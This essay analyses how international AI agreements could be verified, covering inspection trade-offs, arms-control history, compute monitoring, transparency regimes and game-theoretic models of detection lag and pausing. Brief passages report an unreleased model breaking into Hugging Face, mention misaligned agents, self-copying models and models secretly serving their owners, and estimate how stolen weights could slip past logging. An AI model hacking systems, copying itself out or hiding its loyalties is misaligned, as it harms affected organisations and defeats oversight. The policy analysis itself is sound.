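Inspections usually reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions.

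### The two conditions

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A monitors and state B may arm, though the results are similar when each state can do both. In each period, A offers B a share of whatever they dispute, and B decides whether to admit inspectors. B can also secretly spend k on trying to build a new weapon, which succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability t, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors. A never makes a false accusation. If the deal collapses, A may fight, impose sanctions or build up its own weapons, and the model treats all of these as costly conflict.

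Cheating must cost B at least as much as it gains, on average:

d·S·[p + t(1 − p)] ≥ d·p·(N − P) − k

d is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, N is what B can expect once it has the weapon, and P is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. S is the total value both sides would lose if the deal collapsed.

The access that B allows must also leave both sides better off inside the deal than outside it:

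A* + [p·N + (1 − p)·C − k/d] ≤ T

No division of a deal's total value, T, can satisfy both states if their alternatives to the deal add up to more than T. A's alternative is conflict, in which it could get A* by using what its inspectors had learned. B's alternative is to expel the inspectors and then try to arm, with a payoff of C if the attempt fails.

Suppose T is 100, and a conflict without inspections would leave A with 55 and B with 40, so S is 5. Let d be 0.95, p 5 per cent, k 0.5 and N 80. B will not cheat if A's chance of detecting a failed attempt is at least 26 per cent. Satellites and spies give A a 10 per cent chance, and inspectors would raise it to 40. If what the inspectors learned also shifted 2 points from B to A in any later conflict, the two alternatives would add up to 98.5 and the deal would hold. If it shifted 4 points, the total would be 100.5 and the deal would fail,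 even though the inspectors would be just as good at catching cheats.

The chance of detection has to be higher when a state could arm quickly or when the weapon would matter a great deal. Detection is harder when the weapon resembles civilian technology. The danger of admitting inspectors depends largely on what other secrets are kept at the same site.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it had hidden earlier work so well that only intrusive inspections could have proved the suspension. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had hidden the programmes was also in charge of his personal security. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and was supporting plots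 against him. Saddam therefore had good reason to obstruct inspectors even with nothing to hide, but American officials took his obstruction as evidence of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. This conclusion is hard to establish because the United States also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. Their explanation of Saddam's behaviour is more convincing, since recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the risk that inspections posed to the regime.

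Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and spies could see the construction, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on military aircraft would have required visits to factories and depots, and Britain feared that visitors would discover how few weapons it had in reserve. Satellites later served the same purpose as the spies. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, limited missile launchers instead of missiles because satellites could count launchers but not missiles.

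The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 required inspections because satellites could not reliably count the land-based missiles it banned, which travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials then recognized that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors demand access to any factory in the United States, including plants working on stealth and radar, and the CIA recommended having no inspections at all.

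One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. According to Coe and Vaynman, the first stages were identical and only the second stages differed in size. Opening every canister would have let the Americans tell the missiles apart, but it would also have shown them the design of the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was allowed to keep. The United States instead developed a scanner that X-rayed closed canisters at the factory's exit and revealed little beyond the size of the second stage. Soviet officials still complained later that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

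The Soviet view of inspections had changed too. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had concluded that Soviet generals opposed them mainly to hide the disorganisation of their own forces. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories, when the Americans had asked only to stand at the gates. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new assessment of the risk, but a leader who wanted a treaty for other reasons would also have been inclined to find the risk small. The scanner clearly made the treaty easier to accept, but it might not have been enough for a Soviet leader who was less eager for one.

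Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the settings they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Those races also had other causes, so not all of this spending can be attributed to the fear of inspections.

### What would an inspector need to see?

Suppose two countries ban any AI training run that uses more than 10^26 computing operations. An inspector would first want to know how many AI chips each country has, and where. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that rate in training, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach the limit, and 100,000 chips would take 29. Counting chips can therefore rule out a violation at a small site, but it can't show what a large site has been doing.

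At a large site, the inspector would have to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model for users. The same chips can do both. Power use shows how heavily the chips are being used but is weak evidence of what they are being used for. If the agreement also allowed some large runs, such as those for narrow scientific models, the inspector would need to know what each run was for. The most direct way to find out is to read the code, training data and logs.

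The records of a training run contain much of the know-how that a rival lacks, including the model's design, the mixture of data and the experiments that failed. An inspector needs to know only whether the run was legal, but would learn the rest while checking and could remember the most valuable parts. By contrast, a chip count reveals a site's size and location, which could help someone plan an attack, although satellites can already find large data centres.

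| Check | What it shows | What else it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | What the site could train | Its size and layout | Possible now |
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside | How busy it is, with clues to the work | Little | Possible now, but inconclusive |
| Limiting the links between chips | That large training runs would be difficult | Little | Proposed, and vulnerable to new training methods |
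| Fingerprinting data that enters or leaves | Whether later records match what happened | Little, until an inspector asks for the records | Research |
| Reading code and logs | What a run trained, and how | Most of the know-how | Possible now, if the records are complete |

Inspection gets harder as AI training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Even at the slowest rate, after roughly two years a site would need only a tenth as many chips to train an equally capable model in about the same time. The countries would have to lower the limit, and inspectors would have to search many more buildings, some of them military. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that as violations need fewer chips, finding hidden computing power is the first part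 of an agreement to become impractical. Current methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they could find one the size of a single rack.

Inspection is even harder once a banned model exists. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different machines, and that nobody knows how to prove a developer has deleted them all. A model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a handful, so inspectors would also have to search very small sites.

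### Checks that reveal little else

The AI equivalent of the missile scanner would confirm that a data centre was obeying the rules without showing how its owner trains models. Chips normally have to exchange large amounts of data during training, whereas a few chips can run a finished model by themselves. One proposal, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore restrict the speed of the connections between chips so that they could serve users but not carry out large training runs. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The weakness, as Barnett notes, is that AI companies keep publishing ways to train models over slower connections.

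A country could instead record what goes in and out of a data centre without revealing it. It would use digital fingerprints, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. If anyone alters the data, the computer will calculate a different code. The country could hand over the fingerprints immediately and keep the data. If a dispute arose, it could show inspectors the relevant records, and they could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had rewritten them.

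However, neither country would trust a processor that the other had built to calculate the fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way around this problem. The paper does not address how to tell whether the work a country declares is legal, so an inspector, or a program that both sides accept, would still have to examine the work itself at some point.

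Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, but it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous coverage. The strictest audits, which combine surprise visits with destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Barnett thinks chip-monitoring devices must advance well beyond today's prototypes before they could withstand tampering by a government. As a last resort, countries could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. This would reveal almost no know-how, but nobody could use the chips for anything.

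States could also let an international body inspect them and report only whether each country was complying. For this to work, both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report violations and keep everything else secret. They might not, given that the United States infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

Rivals have sometimes accepted more exposure than these methods involve. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. This is closer to sharing training logs than to counting chips. But flight data mainly showed how a missile performed, while a detailed training log could help a rival build a better model.

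### Four transparency regimes

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Each government could see how the other used its AI chips, so neither would have to trust the other to comply. The plan compares four ways of deciding who else sees what.

Under total research transparency, almost all algorithms, code and experiments at leading AI projects would become public immediately. Model weights and some of the training data would stay in a database that no person could view directly. Anyone could buy time on the research computers and run experiments on the newest models. This plan goes much further than Kokotajlo's earlier proposal to admit 10,000 outside researchers.

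Filtered transparency would put the researchers and their computers inside secure sites, with auditors from both countries. The auditors could publish reports after removing sensitive details. Finished models could go to other data centres for public use, and the researchers could go home with much of what they knew.

Algorithmic security measures would close that gap by forbidding researchers and auditors to leave or communicate with anyone outside. Both governments would then have to rely on auditors who could tell them very little.

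Finally, the two countries could ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. They could enforce the ban through declarations and physical inspections, without giving anyone access to code.

| Regime | Who sees new methods | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Staff and auditors at secure sites | About 47% |
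| Algorithmic security | Staff and auditors who cannot leave | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale research | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | No estimate |

The AI Futures Project calls these figures very rough and says its authors are not security experts. Even total research transparency would not reveal everything, because some progress comes from better training data, which would stay secret.

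Suppose, for example, that new methods make the monitored projects' chips ten times as productive, and that the leaked share applies to that gain on a logarithmic scale. A secret project using the leaked methods would then get 4.7 times as much from its chips under total transparency, 3.0 times under filtered transparency and 1.4 times under algorithmic security. Moving from filtered to total transparency would make the secret project about 60 per cent more productive. That increase is substantial, but it would be much larger if filtering kept most methods secret.

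The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. The two governments would have to decide which models and methods were safe. If only the developers understood the evidence, officials would depend on people with a financial interest in the answer. Publication would let academics, rival companies and the public look for mistakes, and let many more people work on making the models safe. It would also be harder to hide a forbidden training run among permitted ones, or to train a model to secretly serve its owner.

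A company has less reason to race towards a new algorithm if its competitors will see it immediately. The plan would also have governments limit how quickly companies develop new algorithms, so a secret project would have less to take.

The plan has several acknowledged drawbacks. Secret projects would gain access to more methods. Companies might avoid research into their models' misbehaviour because they could not hide embarrassing results. Leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan, since it would give away the advantage they most want to protect. President Trump's remark that a leader does not open up its technology supports this last prediction.

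The protection for model weights also looks weak in places. The plan would limit data leaving the research sites to about one megabyte a second. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which could leave at that rate in 12 days. Everything that left would be on public record, so a thief who used the whole connection would be noticed. But a thief who disguised the weights as ordinary research data and used 1 per cent of the capacity could finish in a little over three years.

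Barnett's analysis contains a stronger objection, though it was not written as a reply to the plan. He classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people cannot unlearn a published method. Each improvement also lets a secret project use fewer chips, which makes inspections less reliable. He would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, whereas the AI Futures Project would slow that research and publish the results. If governments failed to slow it enough, publication would gradually undermine the inspections that the agreement depends on.

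Sharing methods would also narrow the gap between the two countries, so if the agreement later collapsed, they would resume the race almost level. The model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the most danger in that situation. Total transparency is therefore better suited to an agreement that will last than to one that might collapse. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it largely removes the risk that inspectors will discover valuable methods, but only because the leader has already shared them.

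### Would higher stakes make exposure acceptable?

Katzke and Futerman accept that inspections threaten security and expect this to defeat any treaty covering AI in general. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, and both countries will use AI throughout their economies and armed forces. They are more hopeful about a treaty against superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would look different from most civilian work, and that states could reduce the exposure by keeping large training clusters away from computers that run military AI. They also argue that states would probably accept a relatively high risk of revealing secrets because avoiding a race to superintelligence has such large benefits.

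The earlier numerical example can test the last claim. With N at 80, the deal failed when inspections shifted 4 points from B to A. If B comes to believe that it might lose control of a superintelligence, the value it places on getting one first might fall to 60. The two alternatives would then add up to 99.5 instead of 100.5, so B could safely admit the same inspectors. If detection depended on satellites and spies alone, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 26 per cent to about 5 per cent. In this example, fear of the technology has the effect that Katzke and Futerman expect.

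But the argument also assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which would make a deal harder to sustain. If N rises from 80 to 90, the detection needed rises from 26 to 36 per cent, and the largest shift the deal can survive falls from about 3.5 points to 3. Higher stakes therefore make exposure more acceptable only if governments think mainly of the danger to themselves. A government that expects to control the technology would have more reason to cheat and more to fear from a rival who cheats.

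A government may resist inspections even when the stakes are high. Saddam Hussein faced invasion if he failed to reassure the United States, but he still obstructed inspectors in Iraq because he thought they might help to kill him. Other governments may similarly fear inspections that could expose weaknesses in their nuclear forces or internal security.

The claim that a superintelligence project would stand out is also doubtful. Companies already do their largest training runs to make commercial products, and an ordinary product might be an important step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* leaves open whether such an agreement could be verified and whether states would accept the necessary monitoring.

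Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept intrusive inspections, but thinks they might if convinced that the alternative was a race to catastrophe. He cites the START treaties, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated despite deep distrust. By then, however, both had lived with nuclear weapons for decades and agreed on what a nuclear war would do. American and Chinese leaders have no comparable experience of superintelligence.

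### Starting with declarations

As a less demanding first step, Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and share updates on what their unreleased models can do. He expects this to build some of the trust needed for later inspections and to help each government judge whether the other is getting close to building a dangerous system. These exchanges would go well beyond the incident channel that the two countries announced in September.

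The locations of data centres are the easier part to exchange, since a list would reveal little and would make later discoveries more informative. At present, an American analyst who finds an unfamiliar data centre in China learns only that the country has another one. If China had promised to declare every site above a certain size, finding an undeclared site above that size would be evidence that it had broken its promise.

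Military sites would be the likely exception. A government might refuse to list them, and its rival could not then rule out a large secret training run. Barnett suggests using satellite images, power supplies and chip purchases to estimate what such sites contain without entering them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made a similar compromise, with close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that arrangement by arguing that Iran might have rejected anything stricter.

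Updates on unreleased models are riskier because they could show that the race is closer than either side thought, which might lead both to take more risks. They would also be difficult to check without access to the models. Washington and Beijing could exchange the locations first, then limit the first capability updates to a few dangers that threaten both countries, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers.

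## How quickly secret progress must be noticed

Inspectors may find a secret project too late to prevent it from gaining a lead. Suppose two countries agree to develop AI at half their full speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. The other will be one month of full-speed progress behind if it notices after two months, and six months behind if it notices after a year. It can then return to full speed too, but the cheater keeps its lead because neither can go any faster.

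Three economic models published in 2026 examine how long secret progress can go unnoticed before an agreement breaks down. Their results differ partly because they make different assumptions about what each side can do after it notices the other's progress.

### When nobody can restart

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms developing a technology at the same fixed speed. Each firm can choose when to stop, but it can never start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls as its rival's improves. Until both firms stop, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also fit states.

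If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither firm will push the technology past the point where a little more progress would no longer raise its profits enough to justify the risk, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. Competition may still carry the technology further than a monopolist would.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a firm stopping arrives after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's work. The table gives payoffs calculated from the paper's formulas and example values. In this example, on average, a race lasts one period before disaster and news takes a fifth of a period to arrive.

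| What happens | Payoff to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops first, and its rival stops on hearing the news | 8.0 |
| The firm's rival has stopped, and the firm stops on hearing the news | 9.1 |
| Both firms stop at once | 10 |

Both firms do best if they stop together. But if they miss that chance, each would rather stop second, because the second to stop ends up with the better technology. The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first. This war is short when news travels fast, because stopping second then brings little advantage. Once news is fast enough, how far the firms overshoot the limit on average shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

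When news is slow enough, a firm gains nothing by stopping first, and both may race until disaster. In the example, this happens only when the average delay exceeds 15 periods. At that threshold, the rival would hear the news before a disaster only one time in 16. Stopping is worthwhile at such low odds because the payoff is 10 from safety and 1.2 from racing, so firms would tolerate much less delay if the danger were milder. Even with slow news, the firms could avoid disaster by stopping at the same moment.

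Faster news can also do harm if each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods, willing firms can still stop together, because waiting for confirmation would be too risky. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below 0.6, a willing firm does better to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end an understanding that a larger improvement would restore.

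This trap depends on the stop being permanent. A government that had only paused could switch its data centres back on, so it would risk less by trusting a rival for a few months.

### When either side can speed up again

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists let each firm change its speed at any time. They add a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research can handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than firms can develop. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above it. When two equally advanced firms pace themselves, both advance exactly as fast as the threshold rises. Each does so because the other will race from then on if it sees any cheating.

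A lag before progress becomes visible weakens this threat, because the cheater keeps the lead it built unseen. The next table shows the longest lag at which pacing can hold. It uses the paper's formulas with one of its sets of values for profits and patience, safety research at half the full development speed, and a constant risk above the threshold. Both columns use the same arbitrary unit of time.

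| Rate of disaster above the threshold, per period | Longest lag, in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Pacing can hold at any lag |

Firms can refrain from racing despite a longer detection lag when the technology is more dangerous, because a cheater also endangers itself. At a disaster rate of 0.75 per period, a race would last 1.33 periods on average before disaster, and a rival would have to detect cheating within about a fifth of that time. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that expect each other to race will do so however quickly they can detect cheating.

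The model assumes that a hidden capability earns nothing and endangers nobody until its owner releases it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so the assumption about danger is wrong. A company can also use a hidden AI model to speed up its own research, which makes cheating more rewarding. These errors have opposite effects on the limit on the lag, so the true limit could be longer or shorter than in the table.

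### The shrinking response window

The third model is about a pause between a leading country and a follower. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long the leader would have to react if the follower secretly resumed work. This is the leader's response window, the time it has to act before the secret advance becomes decisive. Gan treats the advance as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. The follower's progress has two sources:

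monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leader to the follower, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy.

A simplified version holds the follower's own research constant. If the gap is 100 points and the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, it gains 16.7 points a month. If it would also need 12 months to catch a leader that halted, 3.4 of those points must come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, so δ is 13.3 per cent a month. With these values, its catch-up time is ln(1 + 13.3/3.4) / 0.133, or 12 months. After six months it still has 31 points to go, and those take another six months because diffusion slows as the gap narrows and the follower has to do more of the work itself.

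Diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress in this simplified version and 81 per cent in Gan's full model, where research accelerates. Gan calculated these shares to fit the AI Futures Project's judgements of a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, rather than measuring them. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the share in the simplified version rises to 94 per cent with a four-month lead and falls to 58 per cent with an eight-month lead.

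The response window shrinks during a pause even if both countries obey. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a project that starts later can do its own research faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. An observer who looked only at the two countries' capabilities would not notice the window shrinking.

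The less time a rival has to catch a violation, the more monitoring is needed. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race, while a country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors would detect a violation at an average rate of m a month, a cheater escapes notice for a window of w months with probability e^(−mw). A rival that catches the cheater in time goes back to racing, so the cheater's expected payoff is 1 + 2.2e^(−mw). A country gains nothing by cheating if this is at most 2.5, which requires only a 32 per cent chance of detection within the window, or an m of at least 0.383/w.

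Monitoring costs each country 27m, which it will agree to pay only if 27m is no more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The two conditions together require a window of at least 6.9 months, so cooperation can last through month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last through month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is nearly over, and a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these periods.

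A slow response also uses up part of the window. If the leader needs one month to restart after learning of cheating, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8. OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach after finding it. Gan also finds that the pause can last longer if both countries do the same amount of safety research and can verify it. Cooperation is then worth more to each, and the date moves to month 25.5. Freezing the number of chips would stop the window from shrinking in this model, although better algorithms could still shorten it in practice.

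The months in the table should not guide a treaty, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. He also tests the much higher risks that his scenario produces, in which an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader facing that risk would rather stay paused even if its rival cheated, so its threat to restart is not believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

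Just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable would deter a rational country, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. A government that doubted its rival's rationality would therefore find Gan's minimum level of monitoring inadequate.

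### How much depends on diffusion

A follower that relied less on copying would leave the leader less time to notice secret progress. Gan shows this by varying the share of progress that comes from diffusion, while keeping the follower six months behind and equally fast at the start.

| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Response window at the start | Last month of cooperation |
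|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | Never |

The second column compares how fast the two countries' own research would progress if they had equally capable models. In Gan's model, four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If both countries used the same share of their computing power for research, China's own research would run at about a quarter of the American speed, close to the 61 per cent row. The pause would then last eight months instead of almost 19.

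Another estimate suggests that 81 per cent may be too high. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. The total benefit of following is therefore about seven months. A country that owed 81 per cent of its progress to following would lose almost ten months in the first year without it. The comparison is rough because Gan describes a future period of rapid progress, but it gives another reason to doubt the 12-month window.

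Rivals with equal capabilities have the least time to notice secret progress. If either would lose its position as soon as the other moved ahead, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. If a country needed a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, Gan's pause could last through month 12.4, but if it needed only a six-month lead, the pause could not begin. The AI Futures Project proposes narrowing the gap between rivals by publishing research methods, which has the further drawback of leaving them less time to notice cheating.

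### Amodei's case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

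Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

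By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could improve itself, and pace development more generally. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

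The main objection is that American restraint would give away the country's lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify a pacing agreement with China, so it would slow only the United States. Amodei partly agreed in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, calling the claim that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct". He suggested using export controls to build a lead and spending part of it on safety. He gave the example of spending six months of a two-year lead, but the whole lead is now roughly six months.

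Gan's equation supports Sacks about the first month of a slowdown and Amodei about a longer one. In the simplified version, a leader that halts for one month loses 16 of its 100 points, or almost a month of its six-month lead. In a six-month halt, it loses about four months of lead, because the follower has less and less to copy. A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it still progresses faster than the follower can through its own research. At half speed, its lead would shrink and level off at 37 points.

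The benefits of slowing unilaterally depend heavily on how the race ends. In Gan's full scenario, a 12-month American halt devoted to safety research would cut the world's risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, while a joint pause of the same length would cut it to 27 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If the other country carries on until it finishes too, the American halt reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. A joint pause could also continue beyond 12 months, by which point the American halt would have used up the entire lead.

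Some ways of slowing AI development increase the total risk. One rule in Gan's model slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This reduces the risk from the leader's own work from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent. The rule takes effect mostly near the end of the race, when AI is most capable, and lets a careless follower nearly catch up at the most dangerous stage. Amodei's limit on AI improving itself could have a similar effect if it applied only late in the race and only to American companies. A steady slowdown with more computing power for safety works better. With 5 per cent for capabilities research and 25 per cent for safety, the total risk is 41 per cent and the leader stays ahead.

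*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives less reason to hope that a leader who slows down can keep its lead. In its model, the follower catches up and the two then advance together. In one example, a leader facing a rival that will never stop racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. The loss from slowing down is only 1.5 per cent, but it makes racing the better choice. The leader therefore needs to know whether its rival would slow down after catching up.

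ChinaTalk's article argues that American companies could protect their lead by waiting longer to release models. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to learn from models six months older. But outsiders would also have to wait longer to see the companies' progress, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators could resolve this conflict by reporting how capable an unreleased model is without revealing the methods behind it.

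Evaluators would help most with pacing among American companies, since China might not trust them or admit similar ones to its own companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that access is already a problem because companies that promised employee-like access are also trying to protect their intellectual property.

Inspectors can count chips and measure power use, so The Dossier is wrong that they could check nothing. The New Indian Express objects more narrowly to the speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei compares this limit with the missile limits in the SALT agreements, but satellites could check those, while nothing outside a data centre shows how fast AI is improving itself. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were harder to detect. A first agreement on AI could likewise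 include only limits that neither side could break for long without the other noticing.

Amodei's other answer is to slow China down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as wanting to keep the lead over autocracies "as large as possible", and reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. In Gan's model, this depends on the follower's computing power. A pause with a follower that did no copying could begin only if the follower was 11.6 months behind with equal computing power, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter of the leader's.

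Restrictions give the leader more time in the model. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. But restrictions could also make the follower less willing to cooperate. If they raised the leader's expected share of control in a race from 50 to 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from a pause and be more tempted to cheat. With no change in the catch-up time, cooperation would then end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. Export controls therefore help an agreement only if the extra time outweighs the follower's weaker interest in keeping it.

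### The cost of being inspected

All three models assume that every detected violation is real. A real government would have to decide whether an unexplained rise in power use was a violation, and would lose part of its response window while it investigated. If it restarted its own work too readily, a false alarm could end a pause both sides were keeping. Gan also fixes the follower's research path in advance, so the follower cannot respond to monitoring by hiding its work better or investing in more chips.

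The most important omission is the harm to security from inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not what a rival's inspectors might learn. Suppose that exposure lowers each country's payoff by a further 0.3 from the moment it admits inspectors, whether or not it cheats. Each would then be willing to spend only 1.2 on monitoring instead of 1.5, and the shortest workable response window would rise from 6.9 to 8.6 months. Cooperation would end after about 12 months instead of almost 19. If the loss from exposure exceeded 0.64, the remaining gain would not cover enough monitoring even on the first day, and the pause could not begin.
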